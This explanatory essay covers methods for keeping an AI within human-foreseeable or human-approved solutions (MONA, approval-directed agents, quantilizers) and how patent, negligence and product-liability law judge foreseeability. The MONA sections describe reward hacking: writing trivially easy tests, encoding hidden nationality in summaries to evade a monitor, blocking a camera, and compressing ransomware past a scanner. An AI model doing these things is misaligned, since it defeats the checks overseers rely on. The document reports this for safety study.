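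If early AIs used for research turn out to be schemers, Carlsmith would first look for another plan. As a temporary measure, he would consider using them only for work that people can check thoroughly, while cutting off their opportunities to escape or manipulate anyone. He expects this to work better for experiments and proofs than for conceptual research, because a saboteur has less room to mislead people when results can contradict it. He wonders whether a team of Einsteins could have deliberately led physics astray while other physicists were watching for it, and thinks people's intuitions will differ.

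Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that judging whether an AI is safe is partly conceptual work, since it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one verdict. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that humans can do enough of this work themselves to develop trustworthy AI researchers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the stage at which agents do it, because an error there would look like evidence that the AI is safe. In published studies so far, agents have worked on problems with scores, the kind on which both sides expect people to succeed.

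## Can an AI be limited to solutions people would foresee or approve?

In the invented example, a ban on unforeseen plans cut the risk further than better reviewing did, but it also ruled out 400 plans that worked. Nobody could enforce such a ban directly, because that would require a list of everything people foresaw. Researchers have looked for substitutes, such as rewarding an AI only for steps that a person approves of before anyone sees the results, or keeping the AI close to what people ordinarily do.

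### Approval instead of goals

Christiano worked out the approval idea in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives his definition, in which an agent, Arthur, estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, whereas a goal-directed agent would look for the action that leads to the best result.

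Christiano admits that Arthur will pass over actions whose consequences Hugh would like but cannot anticipate. In a chess game, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would rate highest after long thought, which may not be the best move.

The idea reached other researchers under several names. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argued for AI systems that work in steps people can understand and supervise, rather than learning only from final results. Ought, a research nonprofit, expected this to help with tasks such as long-range forecasting, where results are not available to learn from. Karnofsky then wrote about "process-based supervision", which he said he got mainly from Christiano. Byrnes recalls in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that he misunderstood Karnofsky at first, and that clearing this up took many hours and a 7,000-word exchange of comments. One source of confusion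 is that many people now use the term for any training that scores individual steps, even if the system still learns to maximise the total.

### How MONA trains an agent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave the idea an exact form in *MONA*, which proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a check and then exploit its absence. A chatbot that flatters its user is also reward hacking, but in a single step.

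In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step *i* that maximises

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T],

the reward now plus the expected rewards later. An early action therefore gets credit for whatever it makes possible, including cheating. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement, so that the agent maximises

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training goes as follows.

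1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a plan.
2. The overseer, who may be a person or a trusted program, scores the step, including how useful it looks for what comes next. The overseer does not wait to see how the task turns out.
3. The training algorithm makes highly scored steps more likely, and ignores the scores of later steps.
4. The agent takes its next step from wherever it now is.

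An agent might stumble on a trick in step 1 that would make step 3 easy to fake. Step 1 gets no credit for this unless the trick itself looks good to the overseer, so training can discourage the trick even if the overseer doesn't notice it. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a version of this, showing that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not its later ones. The agent still has a reason to make its current step look better than it is.

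Before approving a step, overseers can commission a research project on its likely consequences or ask the agent to defend it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add in *MONA*, a post about the paper, that the agent may work at a speed and scale people cannot match, or "come up with novel strategies and explain to humans why they would work". Nobody needs to have expected the solution, so MONA builds in the recognition sense, but in a strict form, since people must judge each step without knowing its results.

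This doesn't rule out trials. An overseer could approve a drug trial as a sensible step, then use the results to judge the next step. But if nobody could see at the time why a molecule was promising, the training cannot reward the agent for choosing it, even if it turned out well years later.

### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings built to make cheating possible. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards count towards earlier steps.

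In a programming setting, Google's model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a problem description and wrote ten tests for a program that would solve it. It then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another language model had scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for covering the whole problem. Gemini was already so good at such problems that training would have had little to improve, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

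With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. For a program that counts items in a list, it might test only the empty list and then write a program that always returns zero. The model scored well on its own tests and badly on better ones the researchers held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones.

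In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked why the MONA model wouldn't write easy tests too, since they are also correct. Lindner replied that the language model doing the scoring probably has some preference for more thorough tests, although its instructions mention only correctness. He thinks this preference makes it a fair stand-in for a human, who would find ten near-identical tests odd. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone. So MONA's success here was partly due to the scorer's preference for thorough tests, as well as to the training rule.

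In another setting, the model read a loan application, summarised it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

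Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit without triggering the monitor. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and changing only the nationality on each application changed its decisions. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described her finances favorably, and when she was English, it stressed how little money she had left. The MONA model came close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

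MONA prevented the code without anyone having to recognise it. A slanted summary earns a reward only at the second step, and MONA gives the first step no share of that reward. Filan wondered why the model didn't let nationality slip into the summaries by accident and then learn to read it. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak to pick up such faint patterns, and thought that stronger training might pick them up.

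The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world of 4 by 4 squares in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, so it does better if it first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes in two. The researchers computed the approval scores from a program that already behaved as they wanted. When they varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, an agent that looked one step ahead behaved well, and agents that looked further began to block the camera.

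When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores, the agent had to look further ahead to be competent, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it did the task without cheating. Lindner said this surprised him. He also called random errors fairly harmless, since dangerous strategies are hard to hit on by chance. A bias that consistently favours the first move of a hack would be worse.

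### The overseer's foresight

The results depend on approval coming before the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking whether that decision was right. The hidden code came back, because slanted summaries led the frozen copy to better decisions and so earned more approval.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This restricts the agent to plans the overseers could complete, which is close to the expert sense, with the overseers as the experts. In the next, overseers judge how useful a step is, assuming the agent will continue. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one. A less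 safe option is for overseers to rely on a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. But a trader in the loan example could spot the hidden nationality, predict a high reward and drive up the approval without anyone mentioning the trick. In the least safe, overseers carry out the whole task in the real world and copy the reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

Filan pointed out that overseers might reward a hack if they can tell that a step will lead to a high reward but not that it will do so for a bad reason. For example, an AI might propose setting up a company, and the overseers might correctly predict large profits without realising that the company will break the law to make them. Overseers won't reward the hack if they don't foresee the high reward, or if they foresee both the reward and the hack. Lindner agreed that the problem is possible, but found it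 hard to think of realistic cases outside prediction markets.

In the tests so far, the good approval scores came from researchers who already knew the right behaviour. In the unreviewed preprint *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tried to replace those scores with ones that a program learns from examples. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belongs to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval score.

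| Camera Dropbox | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from a known good policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that the MONA team released, so they do not independently confirm the original result. Heath's own runs used only 768 to 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the 11.9 per cent may be due more to the short training than to learned approval.

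### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a different kind of limit, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not that causes a crash. Such an AI is a maximiser, which takes whichever action scores highest, however strange. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the highest-scoring part of a range of ordinary actions.

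A quantilizer needs a number *q* between 0 and 1 and a base distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as human traders. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones until their probabilities under *D* add up to *q*, and draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. With *q* = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of what the traders would do. With *q* = 1, it imitates the traders, and as *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser among the actions that traders would ever take.

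The safety guarantee follows in one line. Every action in the top group has its probability divided by *q*, and every action below it gets zero (an action on the borderline falls in between). If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by each action's harm and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

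Suppose human traders would write a million different plans, all equally likely, and exactly one of them would crash the market. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses at random among the 10,000 most profitable. If the disastrous plan is one of these, the chance of choosing it is one in 10,000, and otherwise it is zero. A maximiser would certainly choose it if it were the most profitable. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which plan is disastrous.

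Repeated use weakens the protection. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices is about 63 per cent. The protection also weakens when a quantilizer chooses a plan step by step. If it makes three successive choices with q = 0.01 each time, a particular sequence can become up to 100³, or a million, times more probable than under the base distribution. To keep the factor at 100, it would have to choose among whole plans.

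The guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution already contains the harm. If 10,000 of the million plans cheat, and they all score higher than every honest plan, then the top 1 per cent are all cheating plans and the quantilizer cheats every time. The inequality allows this, since 1 per cent divided by 0.01 is 100 per cent. The same can happen if developers take the base distribution from an existing AI. OpenAI's o3 cheated in every run of one of METR's tasks, so a quantilizer built on its behaviour there would cheat too.

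The inequality also limits the good a quantilizer can do. If human scientists would find a certain cure in one attempt in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million attempts. To have an even chance of finding it, the quantilizer would need a *q* of two in a billion or less. At that setting, the guarantee no longer excludes anything that people do once in a million attempts. The number *q* works much like the threshold *p* in the any-human sense, because a quantilizer can regularly produce only solutions that the people it is modeled on would produce at least occasionally. Those solutions can still surprise everyone, since nobody has to predict them individually.

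Researchers have had trouble turning quantilization into a training method. Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to choose the right distribution and *q*. A commenter on the newsletter of the research group Forethought said how to train a quantilizer is an open question. Filan guessed that quantilizers would be more capable than MONA agents but harder to set up. Lindner thought neither method was clearly better, because developers can trade safety for performance with both, and he wanted someone to compare them in practice.

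### Staying close to what a person would do

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, has studied agents that are cautious about anything unfamiliar. In one version that Filan describes, the agent knows that rewards can range from zero to a billion, but has never received less than 900 million. It has good reason to keep doing what has worked, since an unfamiliar action could bring far less. Another version hands control to a human whenever it expects a low reward. A third considers only actions that the human has some probability of taking, and picks the best of them.

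In 2024 Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell examined a similar limit that developers already use. Developers train a language model to predict human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning while penalising it for straying from the predictor. The usual penalty, KL divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/β(a)), where π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the new model and the predictor give to an action the new model takes. Cohen and his co-authors argued that this penalty would not reliably control a very capable agent. In a situation with no precedent, a good predictor cannot be sure what a person would do, so it gives even bizarre actions a fair probability, and the penalty for taking them is small. An agent could therefore escape the limit by getting itself into unfamiliar situations. Their alternative relies on a more cautious predictor that asks for help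 when unsure what the person would do.

Farquhar and colleagues also object to such penalties because the distance between two models does not measure how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. A model might move further from the predictor by writing much better poetry than by learning one harmful trick.

Lindner places these methods on the same scale as MONA. All of them optimise less hard than ordinary reinforcement learning, but in MONA the overseer's approval restores some of the long-term planning that the others lose.

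### What useful behaviour is lost

Byrnes's main doubt about supervising the process is that the resulting AI may be too weak to do what people want. His account of how ideas build up through generation, selection and accumulation suggests why, since under MONA the overseer does the selecting. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce an agent's good idea even if its value becomes clear only fifty steps later, but MONA will reinforce it only if the overseer sees its value at once.

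Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one that optimises for the whole task. They write that AlphaGo's move 37 "would be difficult, if not impossible" to get with MONA, because AlphaGo's foresight surprised humans. They consider this loss acceptable for strongly superhuman systems, whose reward may be wrong in ways people can't detect. Where the reward is wrong, part of the loss isn't real. In the programming test, the model with the lower score wrote better programs.

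Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought they had conceded too much. He said the commentators found move 37 unusual but seemed to understand it fairly well once they had seen it, and that Lee did not treat it as a blunder. He thought a top professional in 2016 might have rated the move highly, though a strong amateur would not have. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate a move before approving it. Filan's better examples were some of the opening moves that later Go programs introduced, which look bad until someone plays out about ten further moves. An overseer who can look ahead that far could still approve them.

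The MONA paper also proves that the method can improve on the expert who teaches it. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward the expert could expect to earn by taking over from there. A perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will do the rest. An agent that imitates the expert can at best match them. The proof doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and it measures performance by the same reward, which may be wrong.

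The method does not guarantee safety either. An appendix gives an example in which looking further ahead makes things worse. One path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead prefers the second path, by 9 to −9, and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a hack because that step looks good for some other reason. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent's goals may differ from its reward, and that it might reason its way to a long-term plan that the training never rewarded. The method therefore does not resolve Soares's worry that useful work teaches a system to pursue long-term aims, whatever its reward.

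In the discussion under their post, a reader worried that the agent would learn to impress its judges without being able to accomplish anything. One of the researchers answered with the example of booking a restaurant. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu link instead of the booking page, but would then approve going back at the next step. The agent would be inefficient but not useless. This answer is convincing for tasks where mistakes show up quickly, but an overseer judging work on a scientific theory might approve plausible but useless steps for years.

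Another reader proposed a comparison missing from the paper, in which the overseer chooses the actions. The agent might copy the overseer, find actions that only impress the overseer, or find good actions the overseer would never have thought of. A member of the team replied that the third outcome seemed to have occurred in the experiments, because true performance rose during training. He granted that this argument doesn't quite work for the programming test, where the overseer was stronger than the deliberately bad programmer.

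A reader also asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it works. The reply, in early 2025, was that companies miss plenty of good ideas, and that there was not yet much serious reward hacking for it to prevent. The second reason has become weaker since then, with METR's findings on o3 later that year and the Hugging Face attack in 2026. Patching each hack as it appears also has a drawback. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, and a scanner that catches it. If developers then train the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would gain nothing by compressing the code, because that would not look like progress to the overseer.

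Lindner thinks MONA could be good enough to automate safety research, though he does not claim it could match the best agent that ordinary training might produce with a perfect reward. He often recognises excellent ideas in students' proposals that he would not have had himself, so he expects that an agent trained on his approval could become a much better researcher than he is. He expects approval from better researchers to take it further. Developers might let the agent work for an hour, judge whether its approach is sound, and continue from there, instead of grading a whole day's work by its result. He would make each step as long as possible without letting the agent do irreparable damage within it.

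Filan suggested an experiment that would measure the loss, though it would need a lot of computing power. Researchers could train a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and see how far the student surpasses its teacher. Go has a reliable measure of success, so nobody could mistake reward hacking for skill. If the student stopped slightly above amateur level, Byrnes's doubt would look justified, at least for Go. If it beat professionals, the experiment would show that a teacher's approval can produce moves the teacher could not have found.

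## How do patent law, liability law and safety standards decide who should have foreseen something?

Researchers who train an AI on an overseer's approval can choose the overseer. Patent examiners and judges also have to decide what was foreseeable, but the law already specifies whose foresight counts.

### The person skilled in the art

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from using an invention. To qualify, the invention must not have been obvious to a "person skilled in the art", where "art" means the technical field. The law professor Gregory Mandel explains in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) that people will make obvious advances without a reward, so the public should not have to accept a monopoly on them.

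The "skilled person" in patent law is fictional. Under the European Patent Office's (EPO) *Definition of the skilled person*, examiners presume an experienced practitioner with average knowledge and abilities, the normal means for routine work and experiments, and access to everything in the "state of the art". That is roughly everything anyone has made public, which is more than any real engineer has read. An EPO appeal board, in a ruling described in the EPO's *CLR I D 8.1.1 Definition*, found that none of the accepted definitions credits this person with any inventive capability, which many real engineers have.

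Patent law also fixes the date for judging obviousness. Karshtedt (2021), in *Nonobviousness*, explains that American examiners now use the invention's effective filing date, so anything published later doesn't count against the application.

This is the expert sense of "foreseen", but patent law uses the recognition sense too. The inventor must describe the invention well enough for the same skilled person to make it work. So a valid patent covers something that skilled people would not have come up with but can use once they read about it. Patent offices have granted millions of patents on these terms, which is a good reason not to assume that people cannot understand what they did not foresee. But examiners don't check whether the invention is safe, so an engineer could have built a refrigerator from a patent without learning what its cooling gas would do to the ozone layer.

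### KSR v. Teleflex

The leading American case is about car pedals. In newer cars a computer controls the throttle, so the pedal needs an electronic sensor. Steven Engelgau patented an adjustable pedal with the sensor attached to a pivot that stays still when the driver adjusts the pedal. Teleflex, which held the rights, sued its competitor KSR for adding a sensor to KSR's own adjustable pedal. KSR replied that the combination was obvious.

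The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, would strike down a patent on a combination of old parts only if earlier work, the problem or the skilled person's knowledge gave a reason to combine them. It applied this test strictly in a case about adjustable pedals. An earlier inventor, Asano, had made an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, but he designed it so that the force needed to press it stayed constant. The judges thought an engineer with a different aim would have had no reason to start from Asano's pedal.

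The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). Justice Kennedy retraced the steps a pedal designer would have taken. The designer could learn from one earlier patent to put the sensor on the pedal device and not in the engine, and from another to mount it on a part that doesn't move, because moving wires wear out. The most obvious such part is a pivot, and Asano's pedal had a fixed one. Kennedy called the skilled person "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". He reasoned that when a problem needs solving and there are a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, such a person has good reason to try them, and one that succeeds is probably not an innovation.

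The justices explicitly rejected the designer sense. They asked whether the combination was obvious to a skilled person, not to Engelgau. They also considered whether the result was predictable, citing a 1966 case about a battery invented by a man named Adams. Earlier work had warned against the type of electrodes he used, but the parts worked together unexpectedly well, and the Court upheld his patent. Someone can therefore know every part of a solution and still not foresee that it will work.

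Anthropic's automated researchers would be hard to judge under this test. Refining published techniques suggests ordinary skill, but a method that emerged only after about 150 attempts was hardly predictable.

Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, found that courts held patents obvious substantially more often after KSR, though the shift was weaker in the Federal Circuit than in the trial courts. Mandel found that both later moved back towards their earlier pattern, and that similarly placed decision-makers disagreed strikingly often. In *The Non-Obvious Problem*, he argues that one reason for the disagreement is that nobody has defined the baseline level of ordinary skill. Choosing an observer settles little if judges imagine that observer with different levels of skill.

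### The European problem-and-solution test

The EPO's *Problem-solution approach* sets out three steps that European examiners follow in order. They choose the "closest prior art", usually the most promising earlier starting point, then state the "objective technical problem", and then decide whether the solution would have been obvious to the skilled person.

Engelgau's pedal can illustrate the method. If Asano's pedal is the closest prior art, the difference is the sensor on the pivot, and the problem is how to make the pedal work with a computer-controlled throttle. Examiners have to state the problem without hinting at the answer, so they couldn't ask "How can we attach a sensor to the pivot?"

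At the last stage, under the EPO's *Could-would approach*, the examiner must find something in earlier work that would have prompted the skilled person to make the change. It isn't enough that the person could have made it. This keeps the test away from the any-human sense. (The wording comes from the EPO's 2025 guidelines. A newer edition took effect on 1 April 2026, according to Keltie's *Key Changes To The EPO Guidelines For Examination* (2026).)

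### Mandel's experiments on hindsight

Examiners and judges know the invention when they decide whether it was obvious, so hindsight bias can distort their answer. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) measured this effect by giving mock jurors short descriptions based on real patent disputes. One inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons and marked finger positions on the ball. Another wanted to give a fishing lure a salty taste and put salt in the plastic.

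Both groups read about the earlier technology and the problem. The control group then judged obviousness, while the other group first read one more sentence, which revealed the invention.

Two other law professors, Lunney and Johnson, ran a similar experiment in *Not So Obvious After All* (2012). They asked students to design a cheap toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush.

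| Invention | Judged obvious without seeing the solution | Judged obvious after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball (Mandel, two studies combined) | 34% | 71% |
| Salty lure (Mandel) | 23% | 54% |
| Toothbrush (Lunney and Johnson) | 48% | 70% |

Mandel also tried warning jurors about hindsight, giving them the Supreme Court's standard framework for obviousness, and applying the Federal Circuit's requirement of a reason to combine. None of these significantly reduced the effect.

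Lunney and Johnson doubt that the gap between Mandel's two groups is a bias, because he asked one group whether *a* solution would be obvious and the other whether *this* solution was. But anyone who finds this solution obvious should also agree that a solution is obvious, so the first group should have said yes at least as often as the second. It said yes less often, which weakens the objection.

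Lunney and Johnson's better objection is that a bias is a departure from the right answer, and nobody knows whether the baseball was obvious. In the real case, two judges thought it was, while two other judges and a jury thought nobody had proved it. Lunney and Johnson suspect that people without technical skill overestimate how hard a problem is, and that seeing the solution corrects this.

To test the idea, Lunney and Johnson showed students four possible toothbrushes and said that only one had become a real invention, without saying which. Only 38 per cent judged the real one obvious. When other students first had to write down their own solution, as an engineer might, 58 per cent did. Lunney and Johnson treat this as matching the 70 per cent found with full hindsight, but it is slightly closer to the 48 per cent found with foresight, and groups of fifty are too small to settle which it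 matches.

Judges have difficulty imagining someone else's mind for reasons besides hindsight. In an experiment that Mandel describes, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised 3 per cent.

One remedy is to ask the question before revealing the invention. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel recommends that the American patent office split its decision this way, and he had already proposed something similar for jury trials. Courts have long had a cruder remedy, which is to check whether others tried and failed. In 1897 an American court upheld a patent on a simple change to the sewing machine because the industry's many mechanics had missed it for about twenty years. The patent's owner went on to use the change in more than nine million machines. A failure to find a solution is good evidence only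 if people were looking for one, and they weren't for many of the obscure Erdős problems that AI has solved.

### Does the skilled person have an AI?

If ordinary engineers use AI, the imagined engineer in patent law's test for obviousness presumably should too, which would make more inventions obvious. The law professor Ryan Abbott made this argument in his 2019 article *Everything Is Obvious*. He proposed that once AI becomes a standard research tool in a field, examiners should imagine a skilled person who uses it, and later perhaps the AI itself. As the tools improved, almost nothing would remain patentable.

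In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public how AI should affect its assessment of ordinary skill. *Generative AI and the problem-solution approach*, a 2025 article, sets out scenarios for Europe that range from no impact to transformative change. The European Patent Office's definition of the skilled person already leaves some room for AI, because it includes the normal means for routine work, which change over time. But in 2025 one of the office's appeal boards refused to accept a chatbot's answer as proof of how a skilled person would understand a technical term. The board noted that the user does not know the training data and that the answer may depend on the wording of the question.

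If a patent examiner tests for obviousness by asking a current model to solve the problem, a correct answer may reflect hindsight. The model's training data may include descriptions of the invention published after the date at which obviousness is judged.

Abbott's argument also affects the usefulness premise. If the experts may use the best AI of the day, the premise becomes harder to defend in the expert sense, even though what people can do unaided has not changed and the AI is no less dangerous.

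### What a reasonable person would have foreseen

Negligence law uses a different imagined person, someone reasonable in the defendant's position. In 1951 the crew of the ship Wagon Mound carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing another ship. The wharf's manager stopped the work, then let it resume after being satisfied that the oil was not a fire risk. Hot metal fell onto some floating waste, the oil caught fire and the wharf burned.

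The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, though they could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, which it did. In 1961 the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, decided that the foreseeable fouling did not make them liable for the fire. A careless person has to pay only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and fire was a different kind from fouling.

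The owners of two damaged ships then sued over the same fire and won in 1966. They presented different evidence, and the judges concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small but real risk of fire. In the earlier case, the wharf's owners had a reason not to argue this, because it would have made their own decision to continue welding look careless. The fire and the observer were the same in both cases, so the verdicts differed because of what each side chose to prove.

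In negligence law, a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if it happened in an unforeseeable way. In a 1963 Scottish case, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole and an unforeseeable explosion burned him. The Post Office workers who had left the lamp unguarded were at fault because burns from a lamp are foreseeable. An AI developer could not expect to escape liability merely because its system caused a familiar kind of damage in an unexpected way.

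Negligence also depends on what was known at the time. In 1947 a contaminated anaesthetic paralysed two patients in an English hospital. Disinfectant had seeped in through invisible cracks in the glass. The doctors were not negligent, because nobody in the profession then knew that this could happen. When the case was decided in 1954, one judge warned against looking at a 1947 accident with "1954 spectacles". People find it hard to ignore hindsight. In studies that Mandel cites, knowing the outcome changed the negligence verdicts of 28 and 34 per cent of mock jurors.

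How improbable a harm a person may ignore depends on its size. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that someone is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Rearranged, the precaution is required once P exceeds B/L. If it costs £1,000 and would prevent a loss of £10,000, people may ignore a risk below 10 per cent. If the loss would be £10 million, they may ignore only risks below one in 10,000. The formula therefore supplies the probability threshold that the expert sense otherwise leaves open. In the second Wagon Mound case, the crew could have prevented the risk at no real cost, so even a slight one was enough.

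### The most advanced knowledge

A manufacturer in the European Union can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. Under a 1985 directive, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But the manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on the market.

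Britain's version of this defence depended on what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered. The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording turned the rule back into negligence. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the Court of Justice held that the test is the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level", rather than an industry's usual practice, and that the knowledge must have been accessible. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would read the British wording differently.

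Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with an example. A manufacturer can't be expected to know about research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, but it might well be expected to know about the same research if an American academic had published it in English. He also thought that a single dissenting scientist's warning can be enough to make a danger foreseeable. This is the strictest version of the expert sense, because the standard is what the best-informed expert knows, not the average one.

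An English court narrowed the defence further in 2001. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but could not tell which bags. The judge held that once a risk is known, a maker can't use the defence on the grounds that it couldn't detect the defect in a particular item. If courts treated AI the same way, a developer who knew that its models sometimes cheat could not defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular instance.

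A new directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It keeps the defence but extends the period during which the defect must have been undiscoverable to include the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, as software often does through updates. Its preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The drafters therefore treated the maker as having foreseen that the product could behave unexpectedly, even if the maker did not foresee the particular behaviour.

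### Foreseeable misuse and unknown hazards

Safety rules apply before anyone is hurt. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The provider must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including AI systems.

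The definition of misuse mainly covers how an AI is used, such as when a manager uses a screening tool to decide whom to dismiss. If the system produces a strange plan while people are using it as intended, that is not misuse, so the provider would have to catch it under the general duty to identify risks. The Act does not specify to whom a risk must be foreseeable, though the natural reading is a competent provider. It is clearer about timing, because the provider must keep reviewing the risks throughout the system's life.

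These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with what engineers have not thought of. It concerns vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, as when a camera fails to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them:

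| | Known to the team | Unknown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Keep as large as possible | Discover where useful |
| Hazardous | Redesign or restrict the vehicle until the risk is acceptable | Search for these by varied testing, and show that few remain |

"Known" here is close to the designer sense, since it depends on what the team has on record. But the standard also requires the team to look for hazards it has missed and to argue, often with statistics, that the remaining risk is low enough. This is a better model for AI developers than a rule about foreseeable risks alone, because a team that knows it will be surprised can still limit how often surprises happen and how much harm they do.

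### Observers, dates and stakes

| Rule | Whose foresight counts | When | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | An imagined practitioner of average ability with access to everything published | The effective filing date | Expert |
| Negligence | A reasonable person in the defendant's position | When the defendant acted | Expert, with ordinary knowledge |
| EU product liability | Anyone with the most advanced accessible knowledge | When the product went on the market, and later under the new directive if the maker still controls it | Expert, at its strictest |
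| EU AI Act | Probably a competent provider | Throughout the system's life | Expert |
| ISO 21448 | The development team, which must also search for what it missed | Before release and during use | Designer |

Most of these rules settle the observer and the date before anyone argues about the answer.

They differ more over how much the stakes matter. Hand's formula requires more foresight as the possible loss grows, and ISO 21448 likewise makes the acceptable risk depend on how badly people could be hurt. The AI Act puts its heavier duties on systems its drafters considered high-risk. Patent examiners apply the same test to a fishing lure and a cancer drug. The product liability defence also has a single standard, but governments may withdraw it for some products. Spain has done so for food and medicines, whose makers are liable even for defects no scientist could have discovered.

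The rules also differ in what someone should have foreseen. A patent examiner considers the exact solution, while a judge in a negligence case considers the kind of harm. Chemists who find a drug with an AI's help could get a patent because no skilled person would have thought of that molecule. They could still be negligent if they sold it without testing, because any chemist would have foreseen that a new molecule might damage the liver.

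## How can a claim that solutions were anticipated be tested?

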